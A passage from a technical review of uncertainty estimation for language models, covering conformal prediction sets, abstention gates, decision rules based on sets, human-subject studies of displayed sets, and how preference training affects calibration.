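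Ren and colleagues had fitted Simple Set's level to match the success rate, so these results mainly isolate the effect of the rule for building the set. They didn't test a plain confidence threshold, but Simple Set is close to one. It gives a singleton exactly when the top probability passes the level, so in the sorting test the robot asked for help whenever that probability was 0.58 or lower. However, the person could choose only from the options in the set, and the task stopped if the right one was missing. With a plain confidence threshold, the person could give any answer, so the same number of requests would lead to at least as many correct plans.

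Their other baselines don't fill the gap. In Binary, the model writes "Certain" or "Uncertain". This did well at some success rates in simulation, but it has no threshold to adjust. Ensemble Set replaces the letter probabilities with the model's answers to 20 versions of the prompt, so comparing it with Simple Set isolates the effect of the score. Ensemble Set needed relatively little help at lower success rates, but it stopped improving at higher ones because the model sometimes didn't choose the correct option in any of the 20 versions.

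KnowNo also reached its target of 85% correct plans with two other models in the kitchen tasks, though only in simulation. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L needed help on 67% of tasks, the same as the original, but its prediction sets were smaller. GPT-3.5 needed help on 86%. It favored options D and E and avoided A and B regardless of their content, and calibration compensated for this bias by triggering more requests for help.

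#### A later test with GPT-4 Turbo

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) ran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks that emphasized safety. They also measured how often the robot asked for help when the instruction was clear. KnowNo's original tests had not separated these requests from useful ones. A method succeeded if its prediction set, or its single answer, included what the user wanted. The conformal methods had a target success rate of 85%.

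| Method | Success | Requests for help | Requests when the instruction was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% |
| Model writes the set itself | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning examples, conformal set | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% |
| Reasoning examples, model writes the set itself | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% |

In the second row, the model lists the options it considers valid. This was the worst method in the original study, but with GPT-4 Turbo it came within 2 points of KnowNo's success rate and led to far fewer unnecessary questions. The last two rows show results for the method that Liang and colleagues propose, which gives the model worked examples of how to reason about unclear instructions.

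The first and third rows use the same conformal procedure and target, so the difference between them comes from the model's input and the resulting scores. Better scores cut requests for help by 14.5 points without lowering the success rate. The last two rows compare two ways of making a set from similar reasoning. The model's own list did better, but it has no guarantee, and the conformal version had a target of only 85%. None of the methods was a confidence threshold.

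### Set size as a measure of uncertainty

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, used prediction sets to rank models rather than to decide which questions to answer. They tested nine families of open models on five tasks, each with 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". They measured a model's uncertainty by its mean set size at 90% coverage, averaged over the fixed and adaptive rules and three prompts.

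More accurate models usually had smaller prediction sets, but there were exceptions. When choosing the most likely continuation of an event, Qwen-14B was right 91.0% of the time and its sets averaged 2.02 options, while Yi-6B was right 76.5% of the time and its sets averaged 1.88. When choosing a reply in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was right 43.7% of the time and MPT-7B 24.4%, but their sets were almost the same size, averaging 3.63 and 3.59 options.

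The last pair shows how little average set size can reveal about a weak model. A model that excluded the two extra options and selected at random from the other four could reach 90% coverage by including each with 90% probability, for an average set size of 3.6. InternLM-7B's top answer was correct much more often than chance, but its sets were no smaller than these random sets.

Ye and colleagues also compared set size with entropy, using InternLM-7B. They converted the entropy H, measured in bits, into an equivalent number of options, 2^H. This averaged 3.40 options, almost the same as the conformal sets' average of 3.41. But coverage ranged from 83% to 96% across tasks for the entropy-based sets, and only from 90% to 93% for the conformal sets.

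They take this as an advantage of conformal prediction over entropy. But the comparison isolates the effect of using calibration data, because the conformal sets had a threshold fitted to each task and the entropy-based sets did not. A developer could fit an entropy threshold to the same data, as in the debate study. A second comparison used expected calibration error, which averaged 8.35% for conformal prediction, 8.46% for entropy and 8.61% for the top probability. Those values are nearly equal, and calibration error doesn't measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

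The benchmark does show that set size helps predict whether a model's answer to a question is right. On general-knowledge questions, InternLM-7B's top answer was right 80% of the time when the fixed rule gave a singleton, 60% with two options and 13% with all six. Sets of three and four options had nearly the same accuracy, 41% and 40%. One in five singletons was wrong at a 90% coverage target, so even with this model, a developer couldn't reach 90% accuracy by answering only when the fixed rule gave a singleton. The published figures don't include the share of questions with each set size, which is needed to compare set size with a confidence threshold.

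*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a later study of medical questions, uses set size in the same way. It measures set size alongside how often a model picks an explicit option to abstain, so the set doesn't determine whether the model answers.

### Learning the thresholds

In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) train a gate that can give a single answer, give a list or abstain. A small neural network outputs two miss rates, and the calibration data turn them into two thresholds. If p₁ is the top probability, the gate usually gives one answer when 1 − p₁ is below the lower threshold, a list when it is between the two and no answer when it is above the higher one. Near the thresholds, it chooses partly at random.

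Reinforcement learning adjusts the network using a reward that rises with accuracy and a balanced mix of the three outcomes, and falls with larger sets and more abstentions. On five text tasks with Yi-34B, the learned policy had an average AUC of 0.80 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.71 for the fixed rule and 0.68 for the adaptive rule. The policy also had a higher area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which averages accuracy over different answer rates.

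The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of the thresholds, but letting the policy abstain also changes the form of its output. The baselines lack an ordinary confidence threshold, an important omission because the learned gate decides from the top probability alone. It is a confidence gate with two thresholds, so its success can't show that set size is a better signal than confidence.

Tayebati and colleagues also computed the reward on the test set, so the policy learned from answers that should have been kept for the final test, and the results are probably too favorable. When measuring coverage, they gave credit for abstaining if an explicit answer would have been wrong, so their 90% isn't the usual set coverage. With Qwen-14B on document summaries, the AUC was 0.35 for the policy, 0.13 for the fixed rule and 0.26 for the adaptive rule, all worse than ranking the answers at random.

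### Comparisons at matched answer rates

Two gates with equal set coverage may not be comparable, because they can let through very different shares of questions. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, and coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. But at 90% coverage, Qwen gave singletons (sets with only one answer) on 23% of the English questions, while Jais gave them on 1% of the English questions and 0.2% of the Arabic ones. Jais would therefore almost never answer under a gate that requires a singleton. Rescaling Qwen's probabilities also reduced its singletons on the English questions from 30% to 23%, at almost the same coverage.

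The standard alternative is a *risk–coverage curve*, where "coverage" means the answer rate. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that moving the threshold on a score gives an error rate for each answer rate, and that the area under the curve summarizes these error rates. Comparing two signals at a single answer rate isn't enough to tell which is better, because their curves may cross.

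*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compares only scalar signals, but a comparison of prediction sets and confidence scores would need the same kind of design. The paper keeps the predictions fixed, ranks them by each uncertainty signal and retains the same number each time, so the signals differ only in which predictions are retained. It also reports results separately for answer rates of 90% or more, since many systems can defer only a few cases.

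*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) compares different scores for building prediction sets and keeps the form of output the same, which isolates the effect of the score. The model answers when its prediction set is no larger than a chosen size, and otherwise defers to a person or a stronger model. On a 15-option version of TruthfulQA with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a score optimized for conformal prediction led to fewer deferrals at similar or better accuracy. On ten-option MMLU with a small Phi-3 model, it made almost no difference.

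Chau and colleagues compared set size with top probability at matched answer rates, but only on image classifiers. Set size did no better than the probabilities it came from. The same test would be simple to run on a language model. A developer would build prediction sets at several coverage targets and count the singletons at each one, then accept the same number of questions by highest top probability and compare the two groups' error rates. The developer can reuse the same stored probabilities throughout, so the test needs no further calls to the model.

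## When is a list of candidate answers worth more than a single number?

A singleton gate uses only the length of a prediction set, not which answers are in it. The answers themselves become useful when someone can do more than accept or reject the model's first choice, for example by taking an action that works for every answer on the list. How much this helps depends on whether that person wants the best average result or protection against a bad one.

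### Average results or a guaranteed minimum

Suppose every action has a known *utility*, a number for how good the outcome would be, under each possible correct answer. Someone who wants the highest average utility needs probabilities for all the answers. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that, if these probabilities are calibrated, no policy based on them does better on average than treating them as true and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities must be calibrated jointly, meaning that among all cases with the same probabilities for all the answers, each answer is correct as often as its probability indicates.

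Their new results concern a risk-averse person, who wants a minimum utility that holds with high probability. In each case x, this person chooses an action a(x) and a floor ν(x) such that

P(utility of a(x) ≥ ν(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

and wants the average floor to be as high as possible. Suppose the person knows only the prediction set and that its coverage is at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule is then to find each action's lowest utility over the answers in the set, and choose the action for which this is highest. "Best" means that no other rule guarantees a higher average floor against every data distribution consistent with the coverage. The proof needs α to be below 1/2.

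They also prove that a well-designed set is as good for this purpose as the true probabilities. The proof starts with the best possible policy and lists, for each case, every answer for which the policy's action would reach its floor. The list contains the correct answer whenever the floor holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Applying the worst-case rule to this list gives a floor at least as high as the original policy's.

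The sets in this second result depend on the person's utilities, so an ordinary set from the fixed rule may be a poor substitute. Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm that builds suitable sets from a model's estimated probabilities and calibrates them. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the guarantee holds even when the estimates are poor, though poor estimates may result in low floors.

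#### Two bookings

Suppose a software agent has to cancel one of a customer's two hotel bookings, but it's unclear from the request which one. The model gives booking A a probability of 0.7 and booking B 0.3. The agent can also keep both bookings until the customer clarifies.

| Action | Utility if A is right | Utility if B is right | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel A | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
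| Cancel B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Hold both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Cancelling A has the higher expected utility, 7 to 6. A set with a 90% chance of containing the right booking has to include both, so the worst-case rule holds both. If the customer accepted a 30% risk, {A} would be enough and the rule would cancel A.

With only two bookings, a score of 0.7 for A implies 0.3 for B. Suppose there is a third booking, C, and the agent can hold only two. Holding two is worth 6 if the right one is among them and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.7 for A is consistent with 0.29 for B and 0.01 for C, or the reverse. The agent should hold A and B in the first case and A and C in the second. The sets {A, B} and {A, C} distinguish these cases, but the single number doesn't. The full list of probabilities would distinguish them too, and it would also serve someone who wants the highest average payoff.

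The floor holds on average over cases, so the risk can fall unevenly on customers whose requests look the same. Suppose 100 requests all look like the two-booking example and α is 0.1. The highest average floor comes from cancelling A in 33 cases, with a floor of 10, and holding both bookings in the other 67, with a floor of 6. About 10 of the 33 cancellations are wrong, which uses up the permitted 10%. The average floor is 7.3, compared with 6 for holding every time, but a third of the customers face a 30% risk of a wrong cancellation and the rest face none.

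#### A test on X-rays

Kiyani and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four possible actions. Maximizing expected utility gave the highest average utility but led to no action on more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The worst-case rule, using prediction sets designed for it and α = 0.02, cut this share to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

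Part of the contrast comes from the chosen utilities. For a COVID-19 patient, further testing had a utility of 8 and no action 0. For a healthy patient, testing had a utility of 4 and no action 10. Failing to test a COVID-19 patient lost 8 points, not much more than the 6 lost by testing a healthy patient. A clinician who finds so many missed cases unacceptable could assign them a lower utility and still maximize average utility.

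### When the only choices are to answer or abstain

A gate can only answer or abstain. Under the earlier scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c and abstention earns nothing. If the set is {B}, the worst case for answering B is 1 point, so the worst-case rule answers. If the set has two or more answers, any answer might be wrong, so the worst case is −c and the rule abstains. This is the singleton gate, whatever the value of c. Extra answers on the list lead to abstention no matter which ones they are.

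Designing the sets for these utilities again results in a confidence threshold, as designing them only to produce singletons did. Kiyani and colleagues show that when the probabilities are known, the best set contains only the top answer if its probability is above a cutoff, and every possible answer otherwise.

A list adds something once the system can show it to someone. For the melting-point question, answering "tungsten" at a probability of 0.62 loses 2.80 points on average when c = 9. The set {tungsten, rhenium} has a total probability of 0.95. If showing it earns v points when it contains the correct answer and loses 9 when it doesn't, the average is

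0.95v − 0.05 × 9,

which is above zero if v is more than 0.47. An engineer who can look up two melting points might get nearly the full value of an answer from this list. A program that needs one metal to fill in a field would get nothing from it.

### Answers outside the list

The worst-case rule ignores answers that aren't in the set, however much harm they could do. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, look for the action with the lowest expected loss when up to α of the probability may lie outside the set, in the worst possible place. If L_in is an action's largest loss over the answers in the set and L_out its largest loss over all others, its worst expected loss is

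L_in + α · max(L_out − L_in, 0).

In the booking example, let loss be 10 minus utility, so holding A and B loses 4 points if either is right. Suppose the set is {A, B} and α is 0.05, but C carries a large charge unless the agent cancels it today, so holding A and B would lose 100 points if C were right. Phoning the customer loses 5 points in every case. Under the worst-case rule over the set, the agent holds A and B because 4 is less than 5. With the extra term, holding has a worst expected loss of 4 + 0.05 × 96 = 8.8, so phoning is better. Holding is better only if the loss when C is right is below 24.

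This derivation assumes that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α in every individual case, which, as explained earlier, no method can ensure in general. Wang and Dobriban derive the rule under this assumption, then apply it to sets that reach this coverage only on average. They report fewer critical mistakes than with the worst-case rule, especially when errors outside the set are serious.

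### Do people decide better with a list?

How much a list helps depends on how well the reader can choose from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extremes, an expert who always recognizes the correct answer if it is on the list and a reader who picks from the list at random. If the list {tungsten, rhenium} has a 95% chance of containing the correct answer, the expert is right 95% of the time and the random reader 47.5%. The model's top answer is right 62% of the time, so the random reader does worse with the list than by accepting that answer.

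Real readers fall somewhere in between, and theory can't predict exactly where. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a set doesn't rank its members, so someone who wants the highest average utility has no single best way to use it. In earlier studies, some people made their own judgment and checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options. Experts may also know things the model doesn't, such as what a patient said in person. A calibrated probability can then be wrong given everything the expert knows, and a list may give the expert useful candidates to check against that knowledge.

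#### Sets compared with fixed lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid participants. The three tasks were naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the sets to that of the top-three lists and told participants the coverage level.

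The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Task | Average set size | Top three vs unaided | Set vs unaided | Set vs top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

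All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference of 0.3. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers. In a repeat of the task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

The trial is good evidence that sets of varying length help more than fixed-length lists, but it doesn't compare them with confidence scores. Participants saw no probabilities, and the top-three lists didn't show which answer the model ranked first. A set with only one answer does show this, and the sets helped most when they had only one answer. Showing the model's top answer and its probability might have helped as much as the sets did. On emotions and names, the model's top answer alone was also more accurate than the participants were with any of the aids.

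People given prediction sets were faster on the names task (d = 0.9 against both other groups), but there was no significant difference in speed on the other two tasks.

#### Sets compared with displayed probabilities

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with probabilities in a preregistered experiment with 600 people. Each person labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They worked with no help, with the model's top answer and its probability, with its top ten answers and their probabilities, or with a 95% conformal set listed in order of confidence but without probabilities. Twelve of the 16 images were heavily distorted, for example by blur or frost, in ways that the model's calibration data did not include.

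The table shows estimated accuracy for the groups of images where the displays differed most. "Easy" and "hard" refer to difficulty for the model, and a dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, sets of about 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, sets of about 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
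| Distorted, hard, sets of about 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy distorted images, every display contained the correct label, yet people with sets were 10 points less accurate than people who saw only the top answer. The sets' length doesn't seem to be the reason, because people did about as badly with the shorter sets, which averaged 5 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the probabilities may have helped people find the right label. On the hard distorted images, people did better with sets than with either display that showed probabilities, but the sets were also much longer. They contained the correct label for 90% of these images, compared with 60% and 20% for the top ten. Even so, people with sets were right only about half the time, and with the longest sets they did no better than people with no help.

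Across all images, accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The small lead for sets depends on the mix of images and might disappear with fewer hard, distorted ones. People with sets or ten answers also took slightly longer than the others. None of the displays combined a conformal set with the probability of each answer, so the results don't show whether the two help more together.

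Restricting people to the set may prevent some of these mistakes. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labeled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any label. But if the set doesn't include the correct answer, people restricted to it can't choose that answer.

#### How lists can mislead

Readers may take the coverage figure to apply to the particular list they are shown. Hullman and colleagues found this mistake even in published research, where some authors describe conformal sets as measures of uncertainty for individual predictions. In the earlier example with a 90% target, the question about an obscure treaty got the set {C}, although the model gave C a probability of only 0.31. Someone who sees "{C}, 90% coverage" could reasonably conclude that C is 90% likely to be correct. Showing the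 0.31 beside the set would make that misreading much less likely.

Prediction sets can also improve people's accuracy more on some groups of cases than on others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found such unequal gains in three further preregistered experiments. Calibrating each group separately to equalize coverage made the inequality worse. The model is less accurate on the harder group, so equal coverage requires larger sets for that group and smaller ones for the easier group. People's accuracy depends more on a set's size than on its coverage, so the easier group benefits more. The researchers recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead.

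### Asking the user

An agent can also use the list to write a question, as the KnowNo robots did. In the two-booking example, a score of 0.7 is enough to trigger a question, but the agent needs the set to ask "Do you mean A or B?" If the customer's reply identifies the right booking, the agent earns the full 10 points, so asking is better than cancelling A as long as the penalty for asking is less than 3 points.

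den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, apply this to chatbots that match each message to one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as reporting a lost card. If the set contains one intent, the chatbot acts on it. If it contains a few, a language model turns them into a clarifying question. If it contains more than a chosen limit, which they advise keeping at seven or below, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase or passes the conversation to a person.

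They report better results than simpler rules on all seven of their datasets, but those rules were weak baselines. The first returns every intent with a score above 1 − α, or the top five if there are none. When α is below 1/2, at most one intent can score that high, so this rule always returns either one intent or five. The second returns only the intents above 1 − α, and the third always returns the top five. A stronger baseline would use calibration data to choose a confidence threshold for acting, and offer the two or three most likely intents when the score falls below it.

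Coverage could be below the target for messages that lead to a question. But leaving out the correct intent does less harm there than in a set with only one intent, because the user can reply that none of the options is right.

When several questions are possible, the system also has to choose one. The image-search system in Tran, Le and colleagues' *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) asks a question only when the prediction set is large. It picks the question with the largest *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the reply will reduce entropy. With four equally likely candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them two and two gains 1 bit, while one that separates a single candidate from the other three gains 0.81 bits. The choice depends on the candidates' probabilities as well as on the list. Tran, Le and colleagues tested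 the system with a simulated user, so their results don't show how many questions a real person would put up with.

### Less specific answers

A system can also replace a list with one vaguer statement that is true of everything on it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, build such statements in four steps:

1. Draw 100 answers to the question from the model and group them by meaning.
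2. Start a list with the most common answer and add others in order of similarity to it. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, then 2019 comes before 2016 even if the model gave 2016 more often, because a statement can more easily describe neighboring dates.
3. For lists of increasing length, have a language model write a statement that fits the answers on the list and excludes the rest.
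4. Use calibration data and Learn Then Test to choose what share of the 100 samples the list must include for the statements to reach a target accuracy.

For example, the model incorrectly named Kiev as the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman. The less specific answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was correct.

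The test used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to answer the questions and the larger GPT-4o to write the statements. On SimpleQA, Llama's vaguer answers were correct more often than GPT-4o's specific ones, which were correct 38.2% of the time. On SimpleQA and a set of real search questions, accuracy rose steadily as the answers became less specific. Abstaining when the most common answer was too rare gave less consistent gains, and accuracy on SimpleQA was much lower.

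The comparison favors vague answers, because a statement counts as fully correct if it is consistent with the reference answer, even if it tells the user little. Jiang and colleagues also measured informativeness, by how hard each statement was to predict from the question, and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose. For the melting-point question, {tungsten, rhenium} might become "a refractory metal". That is true but mostly repeats the question, because refractory metals are by definition metals with very high melting points.

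A vague answer can also hide the alternatives that a list would show. An engineer who reads "a refractory metal" can't tell that the candidates were tungsten and rhenium, and so can't compare them. Jiang and colleagues checked 53 of the statements by hand against the lists they were meant to describe and found a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91, so the match was good but not exact. They did not test whether people make better decisions with these statements than with a list, a confidence score or an abstention.

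## Does preference training make a model's confidence less reliable?

Most of the gates described so far start from a model's own probabilities, and nearly all widely used models have been through preference training. This training rewards preferred responses, so it can raise an answer's probability for reasons unrelated to its correctness. In most tests, token probabilities are too high after preference training. The training has a smaller and less consistent effect on how well those probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, and verbalized confidence doesn't always change in the same way.

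### How a reward changes a probability

In RLHF, the language model earns a reward r for each response and pays a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a copy of itself from before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

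reference probability × exp(r / β).

Suppose the reference model gives two answers well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is then multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, relative to the second. Its new probability is 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.4), or 0.92. The answer is still correct only 60% of the time, but its probability now exceeds a 0.9 threshold for answering.

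This happens even when the reward measures quality perfectly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes a reward equal to the probability that a response is acceptable, and the same formula applies. In the example, the rewards would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap of 0.2 would raise the first answer's probability to 0.69. Training makes good answers more common, as intended, but the probabilities no longer match how often each answer is correct.

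Unlike preference training, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text in the training example. If 60% of the examples give one answer and 40% give another, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A loss that is minimized by accurate probabilities is called *proper*. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this property to explain why base models tend to be calibrated and why later training can change that.

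DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. For each pair of responses, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing limits how far this gap can grow. If the same response is always the preferred one in the training data, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so longer training can keep raising the model's confidence.

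### When one rescaling can undo the change

*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to correct overconfident probabilities. It divides the logarithm of each probability by one number, T, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

This correction works perfectly if the reward rises with the logarithm of the reference probability. Let p be that probability and let r = a · log p, where a is a positive constant. Then exp(r / β) equals p^(a/β), so the new probability is proportional to

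p^(1 + a/β).

The training only sharpens the distribution, as a lower sampling temperature would, so setting T = 1 + a/β recovers the original probabilities exactly. For instance, with a and β both 0.5, training turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31, and T = 2 restores the original values.

A reward for style or for agreeing with the user has no such regular relationship to the reference probability. The following example has three questions with two answers each, the reference probabilities are calibrated, and β is again 0.5.

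| Question | Reference probabilities | Effect of the reward | Probabilities after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.90, 0.10 | No preference | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Q2 | 0.60, 0.40 | Favors the first answer by 1 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| Q3 | 0.60, 0.40 | Favors the second answer by 1 | 0.17, 0.83 |

The top answer to Q2 now has a higher probability than the top answer to Q1, although it is much less likely to be correct. For Q3, perhaps because the user had suggested it, the second answer now has the higher probability, although it is right only 40% of the time. Temperature scaling can't fix either problem, because it never changes the order of the answers to a question and, with two answers per question, can't change which question has the higher top probability. To fix them, a developer would have to know which answers the reward had favored.

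If preference training mainly sharpens probabilities, a single fitted temperature should therefore restore calibration, and discrimination should hardly change.

### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found early evidence of sharpening. Their paper is mainly about base models, but they also ran a quick experiment on a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, though a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on several separate tests. At that temperature, a probability of 0.92 on a two-answer question becomes about 0.73. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

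Later work suggests the distortion isn't always uniform. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. On three tests of models trained with RLHF, this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods.

OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 made the problem widely known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites them as evidence that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

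A later model can be much better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from US medical licensing exams. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two models differ in many other ways.

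#### Asking for a number instead

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generally made Llama-2-70B's token probabilities less well calibrated and less useful for selecting answers. They then asked whether verbalized confidence was a better choice for models already trained with RLHF. Many providers withheld token probabilities, so they compared verbalized confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers.

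The table shows results on trivia questions when the model gives its answer and a probability in one reply. "Selection score" is the area under a curve of accuracy at different answer rates, so higher is better. It differs from the AUC used elsewhere, and it also depends on how many answers are right. The ECE values may not be comparable with those from other studies, since Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

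| Model | ECE, sample agreement | ECE, verbalized | Selection score, sample agreement | Selection score, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Verbalized confidence was better calibrated than sample agreement in all five models, but in three of them it was worse for choosing which questions to answer. A developer who picked a signal by its ECE alone would have made worse decisions about when Claude 1 and Llama-2 should answer. The calibration advantage also depended on the test. On science questions, Claude 1's verbalized confidence had a higher ECE than sample agreement, 0.265 compared with 0.216. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, verbalized confidence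 had the better selection score in four of the five models, though both signals had high calibration errors.

After preference training, verbalized confidence was often the better calibrated of the two signals. These results don't show whether preference training improved or damaged it, because they compare the signals only after training.

### Reward models that favor confident answers

The reward model itself could make verbalized confidence less reliable. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a reward model from the open project OpenAssistant to score differently worded answers. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82, and answers with expressions of doubt −1.86. By the formula above, even with β = 1, the gap of about 5.9 between plain and doubtful answers would multiply the odds of the plain wording by about 360, whether or not the model is likely to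 be right.

In the same study, the models still expressed certainty more often than doubt even at the maximum sampling temperature. Correcting a model's token probabilities therefore won't necessarily make its wording more accurate.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models are biased toward high numerical confidence ratings. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a reward model benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a random confidence rating to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in their rating, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. When the worse response had the high rating and the better one had the low rating, the reward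 models chose the worse response much more often than they did without ratings.

#### What happened after training

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF on a set of commonsense questions. The preference-trained models gave mostly high confidence ratings, while the pre-RLHF versions gave a wider spread. In their main experiment, they trained Llama3-8B in two separate runs using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and an ordinary reward model. One run used ordinary prompts, and the other added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives the results for verbalized confidence when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

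| Test | ECE before PPO | ECE, ordinary prompts | ECE, rating requests added | AUC before PPO | AUC, ordinary prompts | AUC, rating requests added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Commonsense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
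| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Leng and colleagues summarize their results as showing that ordinary PPO raises expected calibration error (ECE) and lowers AUC. Their figures for Llama3-8B don't support this. ECE fell on four of the six tests when the model answered directly, and on five of six when it wrote out its reasoning first. AUC rose in half of these twelve comparisons and fell in the other half. When Mistral-7B answered directly, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but by less than 2 percentage points.

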